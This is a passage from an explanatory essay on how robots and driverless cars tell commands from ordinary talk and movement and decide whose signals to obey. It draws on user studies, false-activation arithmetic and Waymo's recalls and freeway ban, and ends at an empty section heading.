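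Voice was slightly faster, with about 5.5 seconds between commands compared with 6.0 for gestures, partly because people had to hold each hand sign for at least two seconds. Voice also led to more accidental repeats, because some participants thought the robot hadn't heard them and said the command again, and the robot carried out both. Most participants (71 percent) preferred voice, while 29 percent preferred gestures, which some found more engaging or more natural for showing a direction.

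Designers who rely on full commands also have to handle incomplete ones. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to request shelves from a robotic wall with three movable columns. When participants could use only their voices, 38 percent of their requests for a new shelf and 70 percent of their requests to adjust one didn't mention a column. A human operator secretly controlling the wall worked out the column from where the participant was looking and what they had said before.

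Gestures were ambiguous too. When participants held out an arm with the palm toward the wall, they could mean that a shelf should stop, go back into the wall, come out near the hand or move up. If a robot confused "stop" with "move up", someone could get hurt. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that people said they wanted a high level of control but gave commands without the context the wall needed to carry them out.

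Designers can make people state the details by accepting only a fixed set of sentences. In *A Multimodal Interface for Real-Time Soldier-Robot Teaming*, Barber, Howard and Walter describe a military system in which soldiers say the robot's call sign, then a command such as "navigate to the right of the fire hydrant". The recogniser is less likely to confuse one sentence with another when few are permitted, and in earlier tests on a set of robot commands it was about 99 percent accurate.

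The system also lets simple commands such as "pause" and "abort" bypass the program that interprets longer sentences. That program typically took 0.56 seconds and could take as long as 1.7. However, users have to learn the permitted phrases, and a visitor or a frightened patient may not know them. Designers can limit this burden by using fixed phrases only for dangerous commands.

### "It's cold in here"

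"Bring me that" states the action, but an indirect request may not. Someone who says "it's cold in here" might want the robot to close the window, turn up the heating or fetch a blanket, and pointing may not help the robot choose.

*AdaHome* (2026), a paper on a smart-home assistant, lists commands phrased as hints, including "I'm shivering", "I spilled chips everywhere" and "I can't breathe well with all this dust". The remark about dust is probably a request to clean the air or the floor. But if the speaker has asthma, it could be a request for an inhaler, and a robot that started sweeping might make the person's breathing worse.

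Language models used to have particular trouble with indirect requests. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did significantly worse on indirect than on direct speech, usually because they confused the literal meaning with the intended one. *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some leading models come close to human performance on selected tests of implied meaning, while smaller models often interpret sentences literally. Current models are stronger, but the problem could persist in robots that run a small model on board to avoid sending conversations to a remote server. A shiver would be ambiguous even to a robot that understood language perfectly, because the person might want the heating on or a blanket.

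The right interpretation may also depend on the time of day. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone at a desk who says "It's dark in here", which is a request to switch on the lamp in the evening but to open the curtains in the early morning.

To find out how much trouble a wrong guess causes, researchers had 32 people work with a robot on two tasks: stocking a grocery shelf and preparing an injection of prop drugs for an imaginary, critically ill patient. A second robot made scripted indirect requests so that every participant saw how the first robot handled them. The first robot understood requests correctly for half of the participants and misunderstood them in plausible ways for the other half, for example by treating "Can you...?" as a question about its abilities. Within each half, the robot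 confirmed its interpretation before acting for some participants and acted without confirming for others.

Participants found the work easiest when the robot understood an indirect request and simply acted on it. If it acted on a misunderstanding, they had to notice the mistake, correct it and rephrase the request. They were more willing to accept extra talk when preparing the injection than when stocking the shelf.

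The interviews are better evidence for this difference than the effort ratings. In the statistical model of those ratings, confirmation added only slightly less effort in the medical task. Several of the model's standard errors are identical and extremely small, which often means the software failed to fit the model properly. Six participants said the stakes didn't affect how they felt because they knew it was a simulation, so people might be more cautious with real patients than the study suggests.

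### Noise, busy hands, age and accent

The best method also depends on the user and the surroundings. Pointing works in a noisy factory or a quiet library, where speech is impractical or unwelcome. In the Delft study, even the robot's own fan and footsteps interfered with speech recognition. But IntenBot's silent mode was less accurate on the first attempt than its free mode and required people to aim more carefully. Speech is more useful when someone's hands are full. One participant in the robotic wall study liked to ask for a shelf aloud while reaching for the next object.

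It isn't clear that gestures suit older or disabled people. Zhang and colleagues in Delft cite an earlier study in which older and disabled people found gestures more tiring than speech or a joystick, and liked them less. Some of the Delft students also got tired, and the sign for "rotate right" strained their wrists. A brief, loose point takes less effort than holding a hand sign, but some people can't point at all. For people who can't move their arms, Lai and colleagues provide a phone app that takes the direction from a camera's view instead. Their experiment had only six elderly participants, too few to show whether older people in general would save as much time as the group did.

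The effect of accents is easy to underestimate because several studies avoided it. Most participants in Lai and colleagues' tests were fluent in English, and the second IntenBot study let people use their native language, which would also be sensible in a real product.

We also don't know how much pointing helps when a speech recogniser gets a word wrong. In the first IntenBot study, adding gaze or pointing to a full spoken command didn't make it significantly more accurate. But the researchers had corrected the mispronounced words before the comparison, and pointing had the best chance of fixing those errors. A designer whose users have strong accents should repeat the comparison with uncorrected transcripts.

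### A rule for choosing

Designers can first ask how much harm a misreading could do, then how many objects and places the task involves, and then whether the person can see them.

| Task | Everything in view | Something out of view |
|---|---|---|
| One object, and a mistake would be a nuisance | Accept a hint, such as "bring me that" with a point | Ask for the object's name |
| Several objects or a destination, and a mistake would be a nuisance | Ask for the objects' names, but let people point to places | Ask for a full command |
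| A mistake could injure someone or destroy something valuable | Ask for the dangerous detail in full | Ask for a full command |

The advice on task length has the best support, since hints were significantly less accurate than full speech in IntenBot's longer tasks. The advice on visibility relies more on what participants said. Eight of the 12 participants in the second study had trouble using the terse mode for things behind them or in another room, but visibility had no significant effect on accuracy in the first study. The advice on severity follows mainly from the consequences of mistakes, because none of these experiments exposed people to real harm from a misread hint.

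People don't always need to put every detail of a dangerous command into words. If someone points to a medicine shelf and says "bring me that", the robot needs the name of the medicine but can work out where to take it. People who have trouble saying the name should be able to choose it from a list on a screen, which is just as explicit. For some commands, such as holding out an open palm for hot tea, a force sensor is a better safeguard than words.

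A moving robot should stop for "wait", "no" or a raised palm as well as for the official stop command. A raised palm can mean other things, but an unnecessary stop usually does little harm. The robot should then require an explicit command before it moves again. The exception is a robot that is supporting someone's weight, where a sudden stop could itself cause an injury.

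## Telling a command from ordinary talk and movement

A robot that accepts gesture and speech commands has to watch and listen all the time, and most of what it picks up isn't directed at it. People talk to each other, answer the telephone, stretch and scratch their noses. Before the robot can work out what "that" means in "bring me that", it has to decide whether anyone was talking to it.

### Why rare commands lead to many false alarms

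Suppose a robot checks once a second for eight hours whether someone is giving it a command. Over those 28,800 checks it receives 40 commands and detects 99 percent of them, or about 40. It also raises a false alarm in 0.5 percent of the other 28,760 checks, or about 144 times. About 78 percent of its 184 detections are therefore false, even though more than 99 percent of its checks give the right answer.

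So many detections are false because the base rate is low, meaning that few checks contain a real command. A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because this one misses less than one command a day. The false alarm rate would have to drop to about one in 72,000 checks for only one detection in a hundred to be false.

Several false alarms in a row may be a single mistake. If someone leans on a door frame with a raised hand for five seconds, the detector may raise five false alarms, but the robot sets off only once. Speech engineers therefore usually count events per hour. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), for example, a new event can begin only after the detector's score has dropped below the threshold and at least a second has passed since the last detection. If each of the 144 false alarms were a separate event, the rate would be 18 an hour.

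### Finding a gesture in continuous movement

Gesture spotting means finding where a gesture starts and ends in a stream of movement and rejecting all other motion. Many laboratory tests avoid this problem by asking participants to perform gestures on cue, so the software only has to identify which gesture was made. A simple classifier always picks the closest match in its set of gestures, so it might label scratching one's nose as a wave.

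*OpenZilo* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart ring for controlling robots by speech and gesture. The software cuts the ring's motion signal into segments, compares each segment with a statistical model of every gesture, and rejects any that meet none of the models' criteria. Lee and Kim (1998) used a "threshold model" that fits movement in general, and counted a movement as a gesture only if that gesture's model fit it better than the threshold model did.

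Software can also be trained to recognize when a person isn't making a command gesture. *EITWatch* (2026) describes a smartwatch that senses hand gestures electrically through the wrist, and it puts everything between the prompted gestures into a class called "relax". The paper doesn't claim that this would work on everyday movement. *AnomaSense* (2026), about a wrist sensor that turns on a microphone when it detects unusual motion, warns that a day of ordinary movement will cause more false triggers than a scripted 30-minute session.

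Another method is to wait until the gesture has lasted for some time. The prosthetic arm in *BIONIX* (2025) moves only after eight consecutive readings of the muscle signal agree. For blinks, which the system detects from brain signals, a set share of recent readings must agree, for example 60 percent of the last eight.

If errors in successive checks were independent, requiring two detections in a row would cut the 144 false alarms to less than one a day. But the hand on the door frame looks the same a second later, so the real benefit is smaller and depends on how long people hold similar poses by accident.

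Waiting for repeated detections also causes delay and missed commands. At one check a second, eight detections in a row take about eight seconds. Ten checks a second would cut this to less than one second, but the images would be so similar that they would mostly repeat the same error. If each check detects a real gesture 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all eight succeed only 92 percent of the time. A vote avoids some of these misses because it tolerates a few failed detections.

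The person also has to keep the hand still, and holding each sign for two seconds tired some of the Delft students. A long hold makes most sense for commands that start a movement. It is a poor choice for "stop", because the robot keeps moving while it waits for the hold to finish.

### What OpenZilo measured

Ten members of the research team's laboratory used the OpenZilo ring to control a four-legged robot with wheels. They gave five commands (forward, backward, left, right and stop) in 250 speech trials and 250 gesture trials. The software recognised 94.8 percent of the spoken commands and 92.4 percent of the gestures. The robot carried out the right action in 90.4 percent of speech trials and 88.8 percent of gesture trials, so a few correctly recognised commands still failed. It made an unintended movement seven times with speech and eight times with gestures.

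In another test, participants started the robot by voice, then had to turn it four times and stop it. Gestures were faster than speech. The median time from the cue to the turn was 1.74 seconds with gestures and 2.32 with speech, and for stopping it was 1.24 seconds with gestures and 2.18 with speech. Individual turns and stops succeeded between 90 and 96 percent of the time, but the whole task succeeded in only 70 percent of attempts with gestures and 64 percent with speech. Multiplying the success rates of the five steps gives about the same result, and a household task may need many more steps.

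In a separate test on recorded gestures, the software's error rate rose with the number of gestures it had to tell apart, from 5.0 percent with four to 8.5 percent with eight and 11.8 percent with twelve. A different classifier made more errors at each number of gestures, and its error rate rose by a similar amount. A larger set probably also causes more false activations, because ordinary movement is more likely to resemble one of the gestures.

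Ding and colleagues counted unintended movements only in trials where someone was giving a command, so they didn't measure how often the ring sets off the robot during ordinary activity. They say future studies should count unintended activations per hour of continuous use. We can't tell from the published accuracy figures whether someone who wore the ring while cooking would set the robot off often or hardly ever.

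### Wake words

A wake word is a fixed word or phrase that people say before a command. The software continuously scores how closely incoming sound matches the wake word and activates when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false activations but more missed commands, so engineers hold one error rate fixed and compare systems on the other. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* allows at most 0.5 false activations per hour when setting the threshold. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares models at 0.1 per hour.

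Noise makes it much harder to keep both rates low. In laboratory tests reported in *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions*, a detector using an unprocessed microphone signal missed 27 percent of wake words when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, and 95 percent when it was a hundred times as powerful. Noise cancellation with several microphones cut these figures to 0.1 and 17 percent.

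Mon(IoT)r Lab's *WHEN SPEAKERS ARE ALL EARS* (2020) reports that commercial smart speakers exposed to television dialogue activated an average of 1.5 to 19 times in 24 hours, depending on the model. Only about 8 percent of the activations recurred in at least three quarters of repeated tests, so playing a recording once would miss many of them. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) suggests that sounds other than speech are less likely to trigger the devices.

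Wake words interrupt conversation because people have to say one before every command, and two robots in the same room may respond to the same word. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (Kim, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) describes software that instead uses the sound of the voice, the last eight seconds of interaction and, if available, a camera to judge whether speech is meant for a device. The recent interaction matters because "do it again" sounds much the same whether someone says it to a robot or a friend. Without the recent interaction, a score combining false activations and missed commands fell from 0.95 to 0.57 on a test set that deliberately included many ambiguous remarks.

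The researchers, who work for Attention Labs, tested the system on the company's own recordings. In their example, a home has 100 stretches of speech an hour, eight of them addressed to the device. The software would correctly accept 7.4 of the eight and wrongly accept 1.9 of the other 92, so one in five accepted stretches would be a false activation. With a television on, the false trigger rate rises from 2.1 to 7.8 percent, and about half of the accepted stretches would be false activations even if the television added no extra speech. A stricter threshold lowers the rate with the television on to 3.4 percent but misses more commands.

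Kim and colleagues also report that 97 percent of the speech accepted in their main test was meant for the device. This is hard to reconcile with their 2.1 percent false trigger rate, which would give only about 86 percent, even with the test set's higher share of speech addressed to the device (about 12 percent). They averaged their results over sessions, which may explain part of the gap.

The table converts these rates to the eight-hour day of the base-rate example.

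| System | False activations in eight hours |
|---|---|
| Base-rate example, counting every false alarm | 144 |
| No wake word, television on (Kim and colleagues) | About 57 |
| No wake word, normal conditions (Kim and colleagues) | About 15 |
| Smart speakers near television dialogue in 2020 (Mon(IoT)r Lab) | 0.5 to 6 |
| Wake word limited to 0.5 false alarms an hour | Up to 4 |
| Wake word limited to 0.1 false alarms an hour | Up to 0.8 |

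After transcribing the words, the software can check again whether they were meant as a command. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, had a language model judge 3,667 activations of a commercial voice assistant. At one threshold, the model blocked 55 percent of the accidental activations, but also 21 percent of the real ones affected by noise, unclear pronunciation or similar problems. At the strictest threshold, it rejected no real activations recorded in clear audio but blocked only 3 percent of the accidental ones.

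They then gave the model patterns learned from users' reactions, such as saying "stop" after an accidental activation or repeating a command that the assistant had ignored. At a middle threshold, the model then blocked 41 percent of accidental activations, up from 25 percent, and rejected 6.5 percent of the affected real ones, down from 11 percent. Most accidental activations still got through. A robot would also get this feedback late, because the person says "stop" only after it has started to move.

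### Looking at the robot

People usually look at the person they are talking to, and a robot can use this instead of a wake word. Yun, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Initiation of Interaction Detection Framework using a Nonverbal Cue for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a home robot that works out which direction a voice comes from and matches the voice to a person its cameras are tracking. If that person's face is turned toward the robot, the robot treats the speech as addressed to it. This method detected 70 percent of real attempts to start an interaction, and 82 percent of its detections were correct.

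The robot can also respond to a silent look, which helps people who have difficulty speaking. The person has to face it for two to three seconds, then for another two to three. With this addition, the robot detected 95 percent of attempts, and 86 percent of its detections were correct. But both percentages fit a test with only 20 real attempts, so the sample was probably very small. Real attempts were also presumably much more common in the experiment than on a normal day at home, so a larger share of detections at home would be false.

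In *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras*, Cheng, Hindriks and Belopolsky (2026) had participants read on a Pepper robot's tablet and turn pages by either pressing a button or looking up at the robot's face. Gaze worked 77.6 percent of the time, and pages took about a second longer than with the button. Four of the 17 participants had success rates below 50 percent, one because of reflections on glasses and the other three because they rarely looked up. When text was near the top of the tablet, the software sometimes mistook reading for a look at the face and turned the page too soon.

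Participants found gaze more comfortable and enjoyable but felt less in control. The researchers hadn't told them that their eyes turned the pages, and participants tended to say they had looked up by instinct. Turning pages this way is pleasant, but if a glance could start a robot arm, people would need to know that, because they can't avoid giving a signal they are unaware of.

A vision-language model can consider the whole scene, but its instructions may bias it. In *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction using Large Language Models*, Sasabuchi, Wake and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o that a robot's job was to help people who needed assistance. From camera images, the model correctly chose to help in all seven videos of people engaging with the robot, but it also chose to help in two of the three videos of people who weren't, because the job description led it to interpret them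 as needing assistance. A version that received a written description of the scene and of whether the person was facing the robot got all ten right. Newer models may do better, but designers should test their robots on people who don't want to interact with them.

### Pauses, end words and people who go quiet

The software also has to decide when a command is over. Many voice agents wait for a silence, which is unreliable because people pause mid-sentence. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) cites research in which a voice assistant interrupted people with dementia when they paused briefly. Waiting longer avoids some interruptions but delays every response.

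An end word such as "go" lets the person decide when the command is complete. Someone who says "bring me the knife", then reconsiders, can leave the word out. However, the person has to remember the end word, and the robot does nothing if they forget it or the recogniser misses it.

Silence detection also changes how people behave around a machine. Rudaz and colleagues studied videos of people with a Pepper robot in a French museum in 2022 and with ChatGPT's voice mode in French homes in 2025. They used conversation analysis, which examines talk, gaze and gesture moment by moment. Both systems responded to almost any speech they could hear, whoever it was meant for.

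In the museum, a man spoke loudly and clearly to the robot, then turned and spoke to his companion so quietly that the researchers' microphones barely picked it up. In one home, ChatGPT told a beginner at a card game that each player should get ten cards. Another player disagreed silently, holding up three fingers and mouthing "trois".

A woman with impaired sight, who had never used a voice agent before, asked ChatGPT to read her a newspaper. While it read, she said "oui" or "d'accord", as people do to show they are listening, and ChatGPT stopped reading five times. After the fifth time, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue. She made no more of these responses in the remaining minutes, and the interruptions stopped.

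The paper analyses only three interactions closely, and one of its authors was playing in the card game, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. But false activations clearly cause a problem that a count per hour misses, because the count falls when people learn to keep quiet. Around a robot with arms, keeping quiet could be dangerous if it meant workers hesitated to call out warnings. A team testing such a robot should record whether people talk less, as well as how often it activates by mistake.

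### What an activation signal changes

People can use an activation signal to tell the robot that a command is coming. The signal can be a wake word, a look, a particular gesture or the press of a button, such as the one on IntenBot's ring. Suppose the robot in the base-rate example ignores everything until it detects one, then accepts commands for five seconds. For 40 commands a day, it makes only 200 checks, 160 of them without a command. At the same 0.5 percent rate, this gives 0.8 false alarms a day.

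The robot can also detect the signal by mistake. If this happened four times a day, the robot would make another 20 checks, which would add only 0.1 false alarms a day. The total would be about one a day, down from 144. In practice it would be somewhat higher, because the robot is most likely to detect a wake word by mistake while people are talking, and the next few seconds of talk may well contain something that sounds like a command.

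*VergeIO* (2025) describes a test of glasses that people control by changing the distance at which their eyes focus. The glasses wrongly detected a command in 0.50 percent of the short time windows they checked while six participants read on a computer, 1.45 percent while participants walked and talked, and 2.43 percent while they ate. When the researchers required people to raise their eyebrows first, the rates fell to 0.015 percent for reading, zero for walking and 0.005 percent for eating. But the participants had walked for only about 67 minutes in total, so if the test with raised eyebrows was equally long, the true rate while walking could still be as high as 2.7 false activations an hour.

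The choice of signal affects what happens when the robot detects it by mistake. *Towards Reliable Underwater Diver-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot whose activation gesture, "hold", also makes it stay in place. The diver then has five seconds to give one command, after which the robot needs a new "hold". If the robot detects a "hold" that nobody gave, it just stays in place, though this could be a problem if it was supposed to be following the diver.

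An activation signal adds effort for the user and causes more missed commands. If the robot registers the signal 95 percent of the time, it will miss about 2.4 of the 40 commands a day, compared with 0.4 without a signal. If the signal takes a second, the user also spends 40 seconds a day on it. A button avoids false activations from conversation and television, but people can press it by accident and may be unable to press it when their hands are full. Visitors may not know about the signal, and a regular user may forget it in an emergency, so "stop" should work without one.

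Designers can require a more deliberate signal when a false activation could do more harm. A glance at the robot might be enough before asking it for a drink, while a robot holding a knife could require a button press before it moves.

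## Deciding whose signals the robot should obey

An activation signal usually doesn't show whether the person giving it has the right to command the robot. Anyone within earshot can say a wake word, and anyone in view of the camera can raise a hand. In a care home, that includes residents, nurses, cleaners and visiting grandchildren.

### Who may command what

The simplest policy is to obey anyone. This suits a robot that hands out drinks at a reception, because guests can use it straight away and the worst likely outcome is a wrong drink. The Pepper robot in the French museum worked much like this. In a kitchen, the same policy would have the robot hand a knife to a toddler who asked for one.

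Designers can make a robot obey only people it recognises. This prevents an unregistered toddler from getting the robot to hand over a knife, but the robot also ignores other people nobody thought to register, such as a paramedic or a neighbour who has noticed smoke.

For most robots, it makes more sense to let anyone stop the robot but only a few people start it. Construction cranes in the US already work this way. Federal safety rules normally allow only one person at a time to signal to the crane operator, but the operator must obey a stop signal from anyone. Similarly, the patient can stop the arms of MammoBot, the breast X-ray robot, but only the radiographer can approve the next step.

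The robot should obey "stop" from anyone because identity checks fail too often. Suppose a robot checks each speaker's voice and wrongly rejects 5 percent of commands from registered users. If it rejects a request for a drink, the user can repeat it. But under the earlier severity table, "stop" may fail only once in 12,000 uses, and the voice check alone would produce 600 times that failure rate.

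Restarting the robot needs a stricter rule than stopping it. If anyone could restart it, a colleague across the room might set its arm moving while the person who stopped it still had a hand underneath. The robot should wait until the person who stopped it agrees, or until someone responsible has checked that the area is clear.

Designers can also attach permissions to objects, so a grandchild might be allowed to ask for juice but not for anything in the medicine cabinet. Speech and gesture are open channels, so hostile outsiders can issue commands too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on attacks on robots and how to defend against them.

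### Evidence of authority

A robot has to infer a person's authority from what it can sense, and every kind of evidence sometimes leads it to obey someone who lacks authority or ignore someone who has it.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Who might get in wrongly | Who might be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | The speaker is a registered user | A sister who sounds similar | A user who is hoarse or says only one word |
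| Face | A registered user is present | A twin | A user in a mask, in the dark or facing away |
| Position | The person is doing a certain job, such as standing beside the patient | A visitor standing in the same place | A nurse calling from the next room |
| Uniform | The person has a certain role | A guest in a similar jacket | A police officer in plain clothes |
| Worn device, such as a ring or badge | The signal comes from a registered device | Anyone who has borrowed it | A user who left it on the charger |

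Voice and face identify individuals, so someone has to register each user and remove staff who leave. Uniform and position indicate a role, which is more useful with strangers, since a driverless car can't recognize every police officer individually. A ring like OpenZilo's senses only the wearer's hand, so the software can't confuse the wearer's gestures with a bystander's.

Combining two identity checks reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose a voice check wrongly accepts 1 percent of outsiders, a badge check wrongly accepts 2 percent, and each wrongly rejects 5 percent of registered users. If the errors are independent, requiring both checks lets in one outsider in 5,000 but shuts out almost 10 percent of registered users. Accepting either check shuts out one registered user in 400 but lets in about 3 percent of outsiders. A robot could reasonably require both checks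 before it hands over medicine and accept either before it fetches a blanket.

Errors in different identity checks are often correlated. A surgical mask muffles the voice and hides the face, so a robot that relies on voice and face recognition may reject the same nurse on both checks.

### A police officer at a junction

Driverless cars have had to deal with these problems on public roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that take directions from police officers and construction workers they have never encountered. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer's instructions.

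In early 2019 Waymo released a video of a car responding to a police officer directing traffic at a junction. The blogger brad (2019), in *Waymo shows off how it obeys a cop redirecting traffic*, welcomed it as an answer to sceptics, who had often cited this situation as one driverless cars would never manage. But a reader noted three cues that the car could go: the officer signalled, the junction was clear, and a car in the next lane was already halfway across. A car that ignored the officer's signal might have behaved the same way. The reader thought it would be more informative to see an officer wave the car through without stopping, because the signal would then conflict with the normal rule for a broken traffic light.

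brad also passed on an unconfirmed report that the car had recognised the signal but waited for confirmation from a remote operations centre. When another reader asked how the car could tell an officer from a troublemaker, the blogger replied that people could be fooled too. If only the car was fooled, drivers behind it would honk, which would probably alert the operations centre. This answer depends on the centre having someone free to help.

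A car needs much less evidence of a person's authority to obey a signal to stop than a signal to go. It has to avoid hitting a person who stands in the road with a raised palm, whether or not that person is an officer. Before it follows a wave through a red light, it needs good evidence that the person has the authority to overrule the light. Even then it has to check for cross traffic, because the officer may have made a mistake or the software may have misread the wave.

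### Reading a signal and giving it priority

A car can disobey an officer because of a reading failure, where it doesn't work out what the signal means. It can also disobey because of a priority failure, where it understands the signal but follows something else, such as a traffic light or its planned route. The two can look identical on video. Engineers can fix a reading failure with better sensors or more training examples, but fixing a priority failure requires changing the rules about which instruction the car should follow.

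The news site Futurism describes a video, from more than five years after the 2019 demonstration, in which a construction worker waved at a Waymo car while pointing a stop sign at it. The car jerked to a halt instead of turning left. The software may not have recognised the wave, or it may have recognised both signals and prioritised the sign. Futurism says the cause is unclear but that a human driver would probably have coped easily.

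Engineers could find out why the car didn't follow the wave by repeating the scene with the sign lowered. If the car then follows the wave, it can read the gesture, and it probably failed before because it gave the raised sign priority. If it still doesn't move, they first have to fix how it reads gestures.

A ranking that puts police officers above traffic lights wouldn't have helped here, because the contradictory signals came from the same person. Stopping was the safer choice, since a car that wrongly ignores a stop sign at roadworks may drive toward people. But a stopped car blocks the road, so it needs some way to resolve the contradiction.

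Shortly before the video, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for working with emergency services and found that it "meets industry standards", including in the cars' ability to respond to traffic officers' hand signals. The video is consistent with that finding, because it involved a construction worker rather than a traffic officer, and cars that can respond to hand signals may still sometimes fail to do so.

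### When the officer goes out of view

In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, over their behavior at junctions where people direct traffic by hand. The cars "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals" (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the cars' software on November 6, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

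The car seems to have read the signal correctly and given it priority at first, so the fault probably lay in how long it treated the order as binding. If software decides who may go only from what the cameras currently show, it can drop an officer's "stop" when a passing bus blocks the view. A human driver would assume the order still applied until the officer waved the car on.

Under US crane rules, an operator who loses contact with the signaller must stop safely and wait until contact is restored and the signaller gives a new signal. This suggests that a robot should keep obeying "stop" when the person who gave it goes out of view, but should no longer act on that person's permission to move. The robot also needs a way to continue if the person has left for good, such as asking someone at a remote centre.

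### When too many cars ask for help

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a person to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but they sent so many requests that remote staff couldn't keep up, and some of the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. At some junctions, police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in stages.

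Waymo didn't publish the number of requests or staff, but a made-up example shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive three. If a power cut raises the rate to 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes for an answer. Even if requests then fell back to three a minute, clearing the queue would take about 14 more minutes.

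A power cut makes many cars ask for help at once, so a company that plans for the average number of requests will have too few staff that day. A small team could handle the requests if each car asked at random times. A hospital's delivery robots would cause the same problem if smoke set off every alarm in the building.

The order in which staff answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. If staff answer in order of arrival, the first car may be unable to move until staff have helped another car further down the queue. Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause much longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

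Smith also speculates, without evidence, that the cars may have rejected everything the remote staff recommended. Designers still have to decide whether the car or the remote worker makes the final decision. The worker may understand an unusual situation better, but the car has a more immediate view of a cyclist beside it. One solution is to let the worker approve a route and let the car refuse any movement that would cause a collision, as long as the worker can see why it refused.

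Waymo's remedy is to give the cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. The loss is small if staff nearly always approved what the car was planning to do, and larger if they often corrected it. Waymo hasn't said how often they did. (When a robot should ask at all is a separate question, which depends on how sure it is and what a mistake would cost.)

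What a robot does while it waits for an answer can matter as much as the answer. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably doesn't meet the definition of level 4 automation, which requires the car to be able to reach a safe state without human help. A robot that expects to wait should first move out of people's way, if it can safely.

### California's freeway ban

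On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, California Highway Patrol officers ran a traffic break on Interstate 280, holding traffic behind their patrol cars while a crew cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which a Waymo car edged toward an opening near the patrol cars and paused. The officers closed the gap, and the car returned to the stopped traffic.

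On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the video of the traffic break had attracted millions of views, but that the DMV based its finding of an "imminent hazard" on the cars repeatedly entering construction zones where people were working.

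We can't tell from the video whether the car's response to the traffic break was a reading failure or a priority failure. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, says the car "couldn't recognize" the blockade, which would make it a reading failure. Patrol cars spread across a freeway signal drivers to stay back without speech or gestures, and the software may have treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. Or it may have identified them as police but had no rule that put a traffic break above its planned route. Waymo's engineers could presumably find out which from the car's records.

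The construction closures are just as hard to classify from the outside. Waymo had already issued a recall in June after its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It paused freeway rides in May and gradually resumed them from late July, but the November recall documents list eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

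At the end of November Waymo still had no software fix for closed lanes, so it was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime, the same kind of safeguard as the locked medicine cabinet. Before the cars can return, Waymo has to show the DMV that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV has good reason to ask for proof, because the earlier corrections didn't prevent further incidents. Federal investigators are looking into a similar problem, in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, mostly after the company had installed an update meant to prevent it.

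### Waymo's reply and its safety record

Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". It also paused driverless freeway rides in other states and said it was working with California officials to resume them.

Waymo's overall safety record is strong. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people typically report to police, according to Safe Home Alabama (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers had to adjust for differences between what companies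 and human drivers report. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

But a low crash rate is weak evidence that a car obeys people's signals, because cars seldom meet someone directing traffic and most failures to obey don't end in a crash. Suppose a car met such a person once every 10,000 miles. The 271.3 million miles that Waymo lists would then include about 27,000 encounters. If the cars disobeyed in 1% of them, that would be about 270 failures, and the crash rate would barely change if only a few led to collisions. To judge how well cars obey signals, regulators need the number of failures per encounter. The recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents, but we would also need to know how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

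### When two users disagree

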